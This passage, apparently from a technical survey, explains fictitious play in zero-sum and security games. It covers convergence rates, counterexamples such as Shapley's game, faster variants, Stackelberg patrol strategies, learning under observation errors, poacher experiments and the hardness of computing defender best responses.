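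Wang built the game from rock-paper-scissors. In the ordinary game, with both players making the same choices, fictitious play chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After 900 rounds the combined regret is 40. The runs lengthen because a strategy whose total payoff has fallen behind needs more and more rounds to catch up, so the players switch less often. A game that could shorten the runs again, without reducing the regret already accumulated, would converge more slowly.

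In a game made of three copies of rock-paper-scissors linked by small payoffs, the exploitability of fictitious play after t rounds is of order t^(−1/3). Play cycles through the copies, staying in each for a long phase. While one copy is active, the linking payoffs raise the cumulative payoffs of the strategies in the next copy and lower those in the copy after it, so each copy restarts with shorter runs when its turn comes. Phase k lasts on the order of k² rounds and adds regret of order k. After k phases, total regret is of order k² and t is of order k³, so exploitability is of order 1/k, or t^(−1/3). A tenth strategy, which both players use only in the first round, sets the starting cumulative payoffs and removes all later ties.

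In November 2026, Abernethy and colleagues, now including Lazarsfeld, extended this to arbitrarily slow rates. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per side in which exploitability falls as t^(−1/k). After a prescribed first move, each player has a unique best reply in every round, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up convergence. Therefore no single rate t^(−c) with c > 0 holds for all zero-sum games. The proof checker Lean has verified a formal version of the proof.

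The construction nests one game inside another. The innermost game is rock-paper-scissors, and its play is divided into numbered phases. Phase q consists of runs of 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds and raises the leading total by 1. In the next game up, phase q contains the inner phases q through 2q − 1, so it takes on the order of q² rounds and raises the leading total by about q.

Seven added strategies prevent play from continuing with inner phase 2q, whose runs are much longer. One of them becomes the best reply when the last inner phase ends. The other six then take over for another stretch of order q² rounds, first lowering the rock-paper-scissors totals relative to the leader and then raising them until the differences among these totals match those at the start of inner phase q + 1. The outer game can then begin its phase q + 1. Adding up the outer phases gives a leading total of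 order q² after order q³ rounds, which is the t^(−1/3) rate. The enlarged game serves as the inner game for the next step, and each step adds 1 to k.

Ignoring constants, the rates translate into these numbers of rounds:

| Rate | Where it applies | Rounds to reach 0.1 | Rounds to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | One open target, fixed tie order | 10² | 10⁴ |
| t^(−1/3) | Wang's game, 10 strategies a side | 10³ | 10⁶ |
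| t^(−1/4) | 2026 family, 20 strategies a side | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| t^(−1/10) | One open target among ten equal ones, worst-case ties | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| t^(−1/18) | General bound, 10 strategies a side | 10¹⁸ | 10³⁶ |

The games without ties in which fictitious play is known to converge slowly do not model patrols. Their designers solved equations to find payoffs that make it slow, and in ordinary experiments it tends to converge at a rate of about 1/√t. No theorem yet guarantees that rate for security games in general. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which properties of a game ensure it, and whether convergence in a game without ties and with n strategies a side can be as slow as roughly t^(−1/n), which would match the general bound up to a constant factor in the exponent. A defender does not need these answers to use fictitious play, because the program can compute the actual exploitability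 after every round.

### Averages that never settle

Exploitability can go to zero even if the strategies never converge. Moon proved that in some zero-sum games a player's empirical strategy cannot converge to a single point, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The theorem applies when the player has a region of equilibrium strategies, each of which plays every pure strategy with positive probability. It also assumes that the player starts with no history or from outside that region, and that neither side has a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative against everything the opponent can do.

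One of Moon's examples translates into a security game. Two targets are worth 1 each, and a single guard can stand at either. A third target is worth 3/4, and the guard cannot reach it. In equilibrium the attacker always strikes the third target. If the guard stands at target 1 with probability p, an attack there earns 1 − p and an attack on target 2 earns p. Neither exceeds 3/4 when p is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every p in that range is optimal for the defender.

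Fictitious play keeps crossing this range. Suppose the guard's average p is inside it and target 1 has the better total. The attacker's best reply is the third target, where the defender loses 3/4 wherever the guard stands. Both of the defender's totals rise equally, so target 1 keeps its lead and the guard stays there. p climbs until it passes 3/4, when the attacker switches to target 2. After enough attacks on target 2, the guard moves there and p starts to fall.

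Each crossing takes about twice as many rounds as all the rounds before it. If p = 1/4 after t rounds, another k rounds at target 1 bring p to (t/4 + k)/(t + k), which equals 3/4 when k = 2t. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds, p was still swinging between 1/4 and 3/4 at the end.

The defender's schedule therefore depends on when the program stops. One run might put the guard at target 1 on a quarter of days and a longer run on three quarters. Both schedules hold the attacker to about 3/4, so either is safe to deploy. Their results differ only if the attacker makes a mistake. For example, an attacker who strikes target 1 gains 3/4 on average against the first schedule and 1/4 against the second.

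A defender's program knows the payoffs, so it can stop when exploitability is low enough. Waiting for the schedule to stop changing would be a bad stopping rule, because in these games it never does. Moon points out that players who learn from experience without knowing the payoffs have no obvious alternative to that rule.

Swenson, Kar and Xavier, in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, address the related problem that players' moves never approach equilibrium even when the averages do. In their variant, a player makes a best reply in round t + 1 with probability 1/(t + 1)^r, for some r between 0 and 1/2, and otherwise draws a move at random from its own average. Only the best replies update the average. As best replies become rarer, the strategy each player actually uses in each round converges to the set of equilibria. Learning is slower, however, because with r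 = 0.4 the first 1,000 rounds contain only about 100 best replies.

### Faster variants

In continuous time, each player's average moves toward its current best reply, and a player can switch exactly when two strategies tie. The combined regret then stays constant, so exploitability falls as 1/t, as Harris proved in 1998. Ordinary fictitious play is slower because players switch late. In round 5 of the two-target run, for instance, the guard is still at target 1 although the totals for its two posts are already equal, and the regret rises from 1 to 2. The counterexamples above disprove Harris's belief that the 1/t rate carried over to discrete rounds.

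Several variants are designed to converge faster. In optimistic fictitious play, each player counts the opponent's latest move twice, guessing that the next move will be the same, and so switches a little earlier. In the two-target game, with the same first round and tie-breaking rule as in ordinary fictitious play, the regret never exceeds 2, and play repeats every 20 rounds from round 9 onward. Exploitability falls below 0.1 in round 19 and stays there, whereas ordinary fictitious play first reaches 0.1 in round 140.

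*Optimism Without Regularization* proves that the regret of optimistic fictitious play stays bounded, under any tie-breaking rule, in every two-by-two zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium in which both players mix. For larger games the evidence is experimental. One test used a 15-by-15 identity matrix, which represents a game with 15 equal targets and 14 guards. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret of optimistic fictitious play stayed flat, while the regret of ordinary fictitious play grew roughly as √t.

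Taking turns does not have the same effect. The same paper has a proof that the alternating version has regret of at least order √t from almost every starting point in matching pennies, the two-by-two game in which one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The advantage Robinson noticed in numerical examples can therefore be a constant factor, but not a better rate.

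In anticipatory fictitious play, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2023, each player calculates the move the opponent would make next under ordinary fictitious play, rather than guessing it as in optimistic fictitious play. The player then adds that move to the opponent's history and plays a best response to the updated history. This requires an extra best response for each player in every round.

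Another approach replaces the step size of 1/(t + 1). Markakis and Santorinaios first tried using the step that reduces exploitability the most in each round. In rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting at rock, the best first step puts two-thirds of the weight on paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good replies. If the method picks paper, no further step reduces exploitability and it gets stuck. Their program escaped only because of rounding errors.

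Almost greedy fictitious play therefore sets a small minimum step. It provably converges at a rate of 1/t, with a constant that depends on the payoffs. In experiments on random games, its exploitability was of order n/t, where n is the number of strategies per player. However, each round takes more computation, because evaluating a trial step means finding both players' best replies to the new averages.

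Stochastic fictitious play smooths each player's reply to the average of past play. Instead of choosing only the best strategy, each player gives every strategy a probability that rises exponentially with its average payoff so far. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that this converges. Each player's play then settles on a mixed strategy, but if the amount of smoothing is fixed, that strategy is generally only close to an equilibrium, because even poor strategies keep some probability.

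### No-regret methods and why fictitious play survives

Multiplicative weights applies the same exponential rule to the totals instead of the averages. The attacker chooses column j with probability proportional to exp(ηSⱼ), and the defender chooses row i with probability proportional to exp(−ηCᵢ). A larger step size η puts more probability on the choices with the best totals. As η grows without limit, the rule becomes fictitious play.

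Multiplicative weights is a no-regret method, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds t against any opponent. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a player with n strategies plans to play T rounds, a learning rate of η = √(8 ln n / T) keeps its regret to at most √(T ln n / 2). With ten strategies a side, the average strategies are guaranteed to reach an exploitability of 0.1 within 461 rounds, compared with 10¹⁸ under the general bound for fictitious play. An optimistic version of multiplicative weights keeps regret bounded in every zero-sum game, so exploitability falls at a rate of 1/t.

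No-regret methods therefore have clearly better worst-case guarantees. They are harder to use when a game is too large to write down, because multiplicative weights must store a probability for every pure strategy. In the game with ten guards and 100 targets, by the same formula, exploitability is at most 0.1 after about 3,000 rounds, but each round would update 1.7 × 10¹³ defender weights.

The two approaches combine well when only one side has too many strategies. The attacker can keep a weight for each of the 100 targets, while the defender's oracle computes a best response to the attacker's current mix in each round. The defender's regret therefore cannot be positive, and the attacker's regret alone bounds the exploitability. This reduces the number of rounds needed for the guarantee to 231, and each round takes little more computation than sorting 100 numbers. Follow the perturbed leader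 also works with an oracle, but the user has to choose the amount of noise, which acts as a step size.

Fictitious play remains in use because it has no step size to tune and needs only a best response for each side, so it works even when both sides have too many strategies to list. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the best responses, so the whole run stays the same, whereas multiplicative weights would need a step size ten times smaller to behave the same way. This is convenient for security games, where payoff units are often arbitrary.

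Fictitious play is also easy to extend. Wang notes that it is a form of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general optimization method that repeatedly takes a small step toward the best extreme point, here the best pure strategy. Heinrich and colleagues used this connection in 2015 to adapt fictitious play to games played over many moves, and Heinrich and Silver combined the method with neural networks in 2016.

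## When payoffs differ or the opponent is misread

Robinson's theorem covers only zero-sum games. The security games behind the airport and air-marshal systems are general-sum, and a defender may not know what an attacker wants or clearly observe what the attacker does. Fictitious play still works in many of these cases, but in some general-sum games it cycles forever.

### A game in which the averages never settle

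In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Shapley described a game with three strategies per player in which fictitious play fails to converge. With the moves relabelled, it is rock-paper-scissors except that the loser gets 0 instead of −1. The winner still gets 1, and a tie gives both players 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3, which gives each an average payoff of 1/3.

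Suppose player one opens with rock and player two with scissors. Player two is losing and eventually switches to paper, then player one switches to scissors, and play cycles through six pairs of moves. Only the loser switches, always to the move that beats the winner's current one. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run of the same move grows by a fixed number of rounds. In Shapley's game, each run of the same pair is about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so runs become about ten times as long with every full cycle. The latest run always makes up about a third of the whole history, so the averages keep moving. In the long run, each player's share of rock swings between 13% and 59%.

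*On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) splits the game into a zero-sum part and a part where the players' interests are identical. The zero-sum part is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1/2. The other part pays both players 1/2 unless they tie. Fictitious play converges on either part alone but not on their sum. Shapley suspected that a game where it fails "must contain elements of both coordination and competition".

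The cycling players never tie, and each earns between 0.41 and 0.59 a round on average, more than the equilibrium's 1/3. If both instead open with rock and break ties between best responses the same way, they tie in every round. Their average strategies still converge to the equilibrium, but neither player ever earns anything. In a general-sum game, average strategies can converge to an equilibrium without the players earning equilibrium payoffs along the way.

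Shapley's argument holds under any tie-breaking rule and, with small changes, for players who take turns. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that later work found the cycle surprisingly robust. But the starting point can matter. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, studied a version with payoffs of 2 for a win, 1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. When both players started with their first move, player one had played its second move in 60% of rounds after 100,000 rounds and in 6% after a million. Ganzfried then drew 100,000 random pairs of mixed strategies as starting points, and 33,403 of the runs ended with neither player able to gain more than 0.0001 by switching strategies. At least in this game, a program can therefore try several random starts and keep the best result.

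### Games in which fictitious play still converges

Moon lists the main classes of games on which fictitious play converges. One is potential games, in which a single function of the players' choices changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when that player switches. Games with identical interests are a special case.

When each player has two strategies, convergence can depend on how ties are broken. Miyasawa proved convergence for these games in 1961 under one tie-breaking rule, and in 1996 Monderer and Sela found a two-by-two game in which fictitious play does not converge under another. Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, avoided the problem by assuming that each player has a unique best reply to every pure strategy of the opponent. Under that condition, continuous-time fictitious play converges whenever one player has two strategies, however many the other has.

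Berger's proof describes the state of play with two numbers: the probability that the two-strategy player gives to the first strategy, and that strategy's current advantage over the second. Play then traces a path in a rectangle. The path cannot cross itself, so if it failed to converge it would have to approach a closed loop, and Berger uses similar triangles to show that no such loop exists. The theorem applies to any security game in which the attacker has only two options, such as striking or holding off.

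### Solving a general-sum security game through a zero-sum one

Most security games have more than two targets, but they have another useful property. Guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker if that target is attacked, and makes no difference otherwise. Korzhyk and colleagues used this to match every general-sum security game with a zero-sum game that keeps the attacker's payoffs and gives the defender the negatives of those payoffs.

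The defender's Nash strategies are exactly the same in both games. Only the attacker's need converting. Let bᵢ be the amount the defender gains from cover at target i when the attack comes there, and hᵢ the amount the attacker loses. If the attacker strikes target i with probability zᵢ in an equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the matching probability in the original game is:

aᵢ = zᵢ(hᵢ/bᵢ) / Σₖ zₖ(hₖ/bₖ)

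The conversion works because the defender sends guards where attack probability times benefit is highest. The products aᵢbᵢ in the original game are proportional to the products zᵢhᵢ in the zero-sum game, so the same assignments are best for the defender in both games.

A defender can therefore run fictitious play on the zero-sum game, where Robinson's theorem applies, and convert the result. In the two-target game, the attacker gains 3 from hitting target 1 unguarded and 1 from hitting target 2 unguarded. Suppose the defender loses 2 from a successful attack on target 1 and 6 from one on target 2. The defender still guards target 1 with probability 3/4, although target 2 now matters more to the defender. The attacker's probabilities for targets 1 and 2 change from (1/4, 3/4) to (3/4, 1/4).

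The conversion also works for approximate solutions. After the ten simultaneous rounds in the earlier example, the defender's average was (0.7, 0.3) and the attacker's was (0.4, 0.6). The attacker's average converts to about (0.86, 0.14). In the zero-sum game, the defender could save 0.18 by switching to a best response. In the original game, the defender could save about 0.26, which is 0.18 divided by 0.7, the average of hᵢ/bᵢ under the attacker's unconverted mix. The attacker's possible gain from switching falls from 0.12 to 0.03. In other games it can rise, but by at most a factor equal to the largest hᵢ/bᵢ divided by that average.

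When fictitious play runs directly on the general-sum game, the attacker's replies follow the same rule, but the defender weights past attacks by bᵢ instead of hᵢ and so switches posts at different times. Robinson's theorem does not cover this process, so computing with the zero-sum game is safer.

It works only if the attacker strikes a single target and the payoffs depend only on whether that target has cover.

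### When the attacker has watched the patrols

The conversion finds a Nash strategy, but a defender who expects surveillance wants a Stackelberg strategy. In the example above, the two strategies are the same mix but give the defender different payoffs. An attacker who has observed the 3/4 mix is indifferent between the targets, and the Stackelberg tie-breaking rule sends the attack to target 1, where the defender loses only 1/2 on average. The defender can bring this about by guarding target 2 very slightly more often, which makes target 1 strictly better for the attacker. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender loses 3/2 because the attacker sometimes strikes target 2.

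Korzhyk and colleagues proved that a Stackelberg strategy is always also a Nash strategy if every subset of a schedule is itself a schedule. A schedule is the set of targets that one guard or patrol covers on a single assignment. The condition means that a patrol able to cover targets 1 and 2 may also cover only one of them. Their own example shows what can happen otherwise:

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
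|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single patrol must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The defender wants the attack at target 1. If the patrol covers the first pair with probability c, the attacker earns 5 − 3c at target 1 and 4 − c at target 2, so target 1 is at least as attractive as target 2 only when c is 1/2 or less. The Stackelberg strategy is c = 1/2, which gives the defender 9.5. If the attacker cannot observe the patrol, the patrol always covers the first pair in the Nash equilibrium, because targets 3 and 4 are never worth attacking. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. Fictitious play on the zero-sum game would find the Nash strategy.

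If the patrol could cover target 2 alone, it would always cover target 2 and also cover target 1 two-thirds of the time. The attacker would then get 3 from either target and would attack target 1, giving the defender about 9.7. This Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, as the theorem requires. But always covering both targets is a Nash strategy too, because it also holds the attacker to 3, and it still gives the defender −2 if the attacker observes it. The theorem does not guarantee that fictitious play will find a Nash strategy that is good to commit to.

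That problem disappears when the Nash strategy is unique. Korzhyk and colleagues proved uniqueness for identical guards who can each protect any single target, if the attacker's payoff for attacking a covered target never equals the value of the zero-sum game. The example doesn't meet this condition because the attacker's payoff at target 2 when it is covered is 3, which equals that value.

The airport patrols satisfy the schedule condition because each covers one target at a time, but air marshals do not because they have to fly complete tours. In randomly generated games that violated the condition, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the Stackelberg strategy was still almost always a Nash strategy. When the attacker could strike several targets at once, it often was not one.

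### Learning without the opponent's payoffs

All these calculations require the attacker's payoffs. In repeated play, the defender can use fictitious play without knowing them, because each side needs only its own payoffs and a record of the other's past actions. *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) uses it this way to model an attacker and a defender who meet repeatedly on a computer network.

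Each player i has a payoff matrix Mᵢ that the other cannot see, and earns a bonus, weighted by τᵢ, for mixing more evenly. If q is the observed frequencies of the opponent's actions, the best response is to choose action j with probability proportional to exp((Mᵢq)ⱼ/τᵢ), the same smoothed reply as in stochastic fictitious play. The player draws an action from these probabilities, and the opponent adds it to the running average of past actions, as in ordinary fictitious play.

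The convergence theorems cover only games in which each player has two actions, such as attacking or defending one of two nodes. For a payoff matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they require that a − b − c + d is not zero, so the payoff difference between a player's two actions depends on the opponent's action. Under this condition, both players' strategies in the continuous-time version converge to an equilibrium of the smoothed game. Nguyen and colleagues note that this does not by itself guarantee convergence when the game is played in discrete rounds.

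They then allow for players who choose one action and carry out another. A matrix Dᵢ holds the probabilities of these slips, so a player who intends the mix p actually plays Dᵢp. Players who know their own error rates can correct for them by intending Dᵢ⁻¹ times the mix they want. For example, if a guard sent to either target ends up at the other one time in ten, a defender who wants target 1 guarded 75% of the time should order it 81.25% of the time. This correction cannot produce every mix, since no order could put this guard at target 1 more than 90% of the time. If the players do not know about the errors, two-action play still converges, but to a different point, where each player's actual frequencies equal Dᵢ times the smoothed reply to the other's actual frequencies.

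Observation errors have a similar effect. If a matrix C holds the probabilities that the defender mistakes one attack for another, the defender records attack frequencies Cq instead of the true frequencies q. A defender with an accurate estimate of C can multiply the record by C⁻¹ and reply to q, so play converges to the original equilibrium. If the estimate is wrong, play in two-action games converges to a shifted equilibrium.

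In the two-target game, suppose both players mistake one target for the other 10% of the time, do not correct for it and use very little smoothing. Play settles when the frequencies they observe match the equilibrium, but the guard is then actually at target 1 about 81% of the time. An attacker who knew this could gain 0.81 by striking target 2, compared with the game's value of 0.75. If players misidentified the target half the time, no correction could recover the true frequencies from their observations.

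### Giving recent moves more weight

The usual update gives all past moves equal weight, so an old record can hide a change in the opponent's behavior. In *Fictitious Play with Time-Invariant Frequency Update for Network Security* (2010), Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar replace it with exponential smoothing:

r(k+1) = (1 − η) r(k) + η v(k)

Here r(k) is a player's estimate of the opponent's frequencies, and v(k) is the opponent's newest action, written as a pure strategy. The constant η, between 0 and 1, is the weight of that action. With η = 0.1, an action from ten rounds earlier counts about a third as much.

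If η is too large, the players overreact to each other, as in Cournot adjustment. Nguyen and colleagues found the exact limit for games with two actions a side in which the attacker prefers to attack when the defender is not defending and the defender prefers to defend when the attacker attacks. Let K₁ and K₂ measure how strongly each player's preference between its two actions responds to the opponent's choice, and let r₁ and r₂ be the equilibrium probabilities of the players' first actions. The equilibrium is locally stable, meaning that play which starts close to it converges to it, if and only if:

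η < 2 / (1 + K₁K₂ r₁(1 − r₁) r₂(1 − r₂)/(τ₁τ₂))

This result describes average behavior, with each random action replaced by its expected value. In the simulated example, K₁ and K₂ are both 5 and the limit on η is 0.2536. The estimates settled at equilibrium with η = 0.25. With η = 0.26 they kept oscillating, although the players' overall frequencies still converged. Less smoothing lowers the limit, so players who nearly always make the exact best reply need a very small η.

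With random actions, the estimates fluctuated noticeably even at η = 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive rule, which starts at η = 0.1 and halves η after any block of 50 rounds in which the estimates varied less than in the previous block, down to a minimum of 0.0005. In simulation, this rule converged faster than the usual update. They left open whether play converges from every starting point and what happens with more than two actions.

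### Two games with unknown motives

*Sensor-Reveal Games* (Hespanha and Garagić, 2019) extends the approach to a defender with more than two actions. The attacker decides whether to do something illegal and which sensor the defender sees. For example, a fishing vessel can switch off the transponder that reports its position, at some risk to its own safety. The defender then decides whether to raise an alarm, and is penalized for both false alarms and missed violations.

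For any given sensor, the attacker either breaks the law or doesn't. The defender can ignore the sensor and never raise an alarm, ignore it and always raise one, or follow one of several rules for acting on its reading. Because the attacker has only two choices, Berger's theorem applies, apart from special cases with tied payoffs, and fictitious play converges when both sides use it. The defender needs only its own costs, the sensor's error rates and a record of the attacker's past choices, which may be hard to obtain when the attacker is trying to hide the activity.

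In one simulation, the sensor raised a false alarm 20% of the time and missed a violation 10% of the time. The attacker broke the law in every round for the first 100,000 rounds, and the defender learned to raise the alarm every time. Then the attacker switched to fictitious play, and both sides moved to the equilibrium, where the attacker breaks the law a quarter of the time and the defender follows the sensor about 85% of the time and otherwise raises no alarm. The attacker's average payoff rises from 0.1 to about 0.34, and the defender's average loss rises from 0 to 0.25. Both players used a fading average (exponential smoothing) so they could adapt when the opponent changed.

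Experiments suggest that fictitious play can also work in games with infinitely many strategies. In *Multi-Rate Threshold FlipThem*, Leslie, Sherfield and Smart modeled an attacker and a defender competing for control of several servers. Each player chooses how often to retake each server and pays for every attempt, without knowing the other's costs. The attacker benefits while holding at least a set number of servers. Fictitious play converged in the experiments whenever the calculated equilibrium gave both players a benefit of at least zero. In one case where the defender's benefit would have been slightly negative, the defender repeatedly abandoned all the servers and returned once the attacker's average activity had fallen. Leslie and colleagues could not prove convergence in general.

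### Computation and real adversaries

In these repeated games, fictitious play is a model of how adversaries behave, while earlier sections used it to compute a strategy. The bound on a computed strategy's loss holds however the real attacker reasons, as long as the defender has estimated the attacker's payoffs correctly. When fictitious play is used as a model, its convergence theorems apply only if both sides actually follow it.

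Liu and Halpern tested the model in their game between a ranger and a poacher. With four sites where the chance of finding a rhino is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ranger's equilibrium strategy is to visit them with probabilities of about 0.08, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.39. The poacher's equilibrium probabilities fall as the chance of a rhino rises, from 0.31 at the site where a rhino is least likely to 0.20 at the site where one is most likely. A poacher who matches probabilities, visiting sites in proportion to the chance of a rhino, would instead visit them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

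Simulated poachers with small memories drift toward probability matching even though they always make a best reply. Once the memory is full, each new visit replaces a random old one, so the poacher's estimate of the ranger's strategy fluctuates when the memory is small. Whenever two sites look equally underguarded, the poacher chooses the one with more rhinos.

Liu and Halpern also let the poacher give extra weight to visits on which the ranger caught him. In games of 1,000 rounds with both players remembering up to 1,000 visits, the poacher earned 0.098 a round without it, close to the equilibrium payoff of 0.1. Counting each capture twice raised this to 0.165, and counting it five times raised it to 0.205. The extra weight helped because a ranger using fictitious play tends to return to the same site, so the poacher does better by avoiding the site of a recent capture. Against a ranger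 who drew each visit from the fixed equilibrium mix, every poacher strategy they tried earned about the same. A ranger who computes the equilibrium in advance and randomizes is therefore safer than one who learns by fictitious play in the field.

To see how people play, Liu and Halpern recruited 94 participants through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each played the poacher in two games of 100 rounds against a simulated ranger with a memory of 100 visits, and earned $1 plus 10 cents a point. They sorted the players into three groups based on the last 25 rounds of each game. Some visited all sites equally or stayed at one, perhaps to finish quickly. Most matched probabilities, and a third group played roughly as if they expected the ranger to match probabilities. A simulated poacher with a memory of two visits and extra weight on captures best fitted the matchers, and one with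 a memory of ten visits and no extra weight best fitted the third group.

The simulated poachers reproduced people's overall choices better than people's round-by-round behavior. People returned to the same site 35% of the time after the ranger caught them there and 49% of the time after catching a rhino. The simulated poacher that best fit the matchers never returned after being caught and returned 87% of the time after catching a rhino.

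## Computing the best response in large games

In a security game, the defender's best response is usually much harder to compute than the attacker's. Sorting was enough for ten guards and 100 targets because any guard could go to any target. When routes, shifts or skills limit where each guard can go, finding the defender's best response can take most of the computing time, and in some games no known method finds it efficiently.

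### The defender's reply as a coverage problem

Suppose target i has received a share yᵢ of the attacks so far. When an attack comes there, the defender gets rᵢ if the target has cover and cᵢ if it does not. Let eᵢ be 1 if an assignment covers target i and 0 otherwise. Against this record, the assignment earns on average:

Σᵢ yᵢcᵢ + Σᵢ eᵢyᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ)

The first sum is the same for every assignment, so only the second matters. Each target has a weight wᵢ = yᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ), which is the expected loss that covering it would prevent. The best response is the feasible assignment that covers the greatest total weight. For example, after the ten simultaneous rounds in the two-target game, the weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for target 1 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for target 2, so the guard stays at target 1.

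For this calculation, security games differ only in which sets of targets the defender can cover at once. Xu matched the common cases to standard problems of combinatorial optimization, the search for the best of a finite but often enormous number of arrangements:

| Setting | What the defender can cover | Standard problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints | Any k targets | Choosing the k largest weights | Easy |
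| Police tied to their own districts | One target per officer, from that officer's list | Matching | Easy |
| Boats escorting ferries | Places along routes the boats can travel in time | Minimum-cost flow | Easy |
| Marshals who each fly two flights | Pairs of flights | Coverage by pairs | Easy |
| Marshals who each fly up to three flights | Sets of up to three flights | Coverage by triples | NP-hard |
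| Airport passenger screening | Passengers, within the capacity of each screening tool | Packing | NP-hard |

"Easy" here means solvable in time polynomial in the number of targets. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for thousands of others. Nobody has found one in decades of trying, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

### Solving the game is as hard as replying in it

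It might seem possible to avoid a hard best response by computing the equilibrium some other way. Xu proved in 2016 that this cannot work in general. Fix the assignments open to the defender and let the payoffs vary. An efficient method for any one of the following problems then gives an efficient method for the others:

- finding the assignment with the greatest total weight
- finding an equilibrium of the zero-sum game
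- finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium
- finding the Nash equilibrium that is best, or worst, for the defender

Xu uses the defender's best responses to compute equilibria, starting with the attacker's linear program. It has only a few variables per target, but one constraint for every assignment, which requires that the assignment earn the defender at most some amount r. The solver picks attack frequencies and a value of r, then calls the defender's oracle instead of listing all the constraints. If the best response earns at most r, every constraint holds. Otherwise, the constraint for that best response fails. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver had shown that a test of this kind is enough to solve a linear program in polynomial time. For a Stackelberg equilibrium, the solver runs one such program for each target the attacker might choose and keeps the result that is best for the defender.

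More surprisingly, a program that solves games can also be used to find best responses. Suppose we want to know whether one mixed strategy can cover every target i with probability at least xᵢ. We can build a zero-sum game with the same assignments in which the defender earns 1/xᵢ if the attacked target i is covered and 0 if it is not. (If xᵢ is 0, the payoffs are 2 with cover and 1 without.) Covering target i with probability xᵢ gives the defender an expected payoff of exactly 1 when it is attacked, so the value of the game to the defender is at least 1 exactly when such a strategy exists.

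With one guard and two targets, for example, coverage of 1/2 each gives payoffs of 2, and the game has value 1. Coverage of 0.6 each gives payoffs of 5/3, and the game has value 5/6, which is below 1, so one guard cannot achieve that coverage. A program that solves games can thus test any set of coverage probabilities, and results by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver turn such a test into a method for finding the assignment with the greatest weight.

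If the coverage problem is NP-hard, so is finding an equilibrium. Unless P = NP, no algorithm, including fictitious play, can then solve every game with those assignments exactly in polynomial time. If the coverage problem can be solved in polynomial time, an exact equilibrium takes only polynomially many calls to the oracle, but fictitious play does not have this guarantee.

The theorem allows any payoffs, but a game with particular payoffs can be easier to solve than its coverage problem. Xu gives an example with n junctions and a road between every pair. The roads are equally valuable targets, and a guard at a junction covers every road that meets there. Posting the guards at randomly chosen junctions is an equilibrium, which anyone can find without a computer. But computing the best response to an uneven record of attacks is NP-hard, so fictitious play could require solving a harder problem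 than finding the equilibrium.

The equivalence also covers only exact solutions. If an oracle can get within any chosen error of the best reply, in time polynomial in the game's size and 1/error, then no-regret methods can use it to find an approximate equilibrium. Xu left open whether the reverse holds. The model also excludes attackers who strike several targets at once or choose a path through a network.

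### Exact solvers

When the coverage problem is one of the easy ones, the defender's oracle is a standard algorithm. Consider a patrol boat that can spend each hour at dock A, B or C, which lie in a line. From one hour to the next it can stay where it is or move to a neighboring dock. The record of attacks gives each dock a weight for each hour:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock A | 4 | 1 | 6 |
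| Dock B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dock C | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The largest weights in hours 1, 2 and 3 are at A, C and A, but the boat cannot get from A to C in an hour. The algorithm works backward from the last hour, computing for each dock and hour the most weight the boat can still collect from there. In hour 2 these totals are 7 at A, 8 at B and 8 at C. In hour 1 they are 12, 9 and 10. The best route therefore starts at A, goes to B and returns to A, for a total of 12. This example has 17 routes. Over 24 hours there would be about 1.9 billion, but the algorithm would compute only 72 totals.

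When there are several boats, a second boat at the same dock in the same hour adds nothing. A minimum-cost flow program accounts for this by treating the boats as units of flow through the grid of docks and hours and counting each weight only for the first unit that passes. Xu cites the US Coast Guard's patrols around the Staten Island ferry as a real example of this kind of scheduling.

When the coverage problem is NP-hard, an integer program (a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers) can still find the exact best response, though the time it takes may grow exponentially with the size of the game. Greedy methods are fast but can miss the best response. Suppose two marshals must cover four flights with weights 2, 3, 3 and 2, and the possible tours are flights 1 and 2, flights 2 and 3, and flights 3 and 4. A greedy method assigns the first marshal to the tour with the most weight,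 flights 2 and 3, for 6. The second marshal can then add only 2, for a total of 8. The best pair of tours is flights 1 and 2 with flights 3 and 4, which totals 10.

### Learning replies in continuous space

Guards in a forest can stand anywhere, so there is no finite list of placements to search. *Policy Learning for Continuous Space Security Games Using Neural Networks* (Kamra, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) studies a zero-sum game of this kind. Lumberjacks enter a circular forest of radius 1 and walk straight toward the center. Each stops somewhere, cuts every tree within 0.04 of that point and leaves the same way. Guards hide in the forest, and a lumberjack whose path passes within 0.1 of a guard loses the wood and receives a penalty. Even a coarse grid of 36 directions and ten distances gives eight guards about 2.8 × 10²⁰ possible placements.

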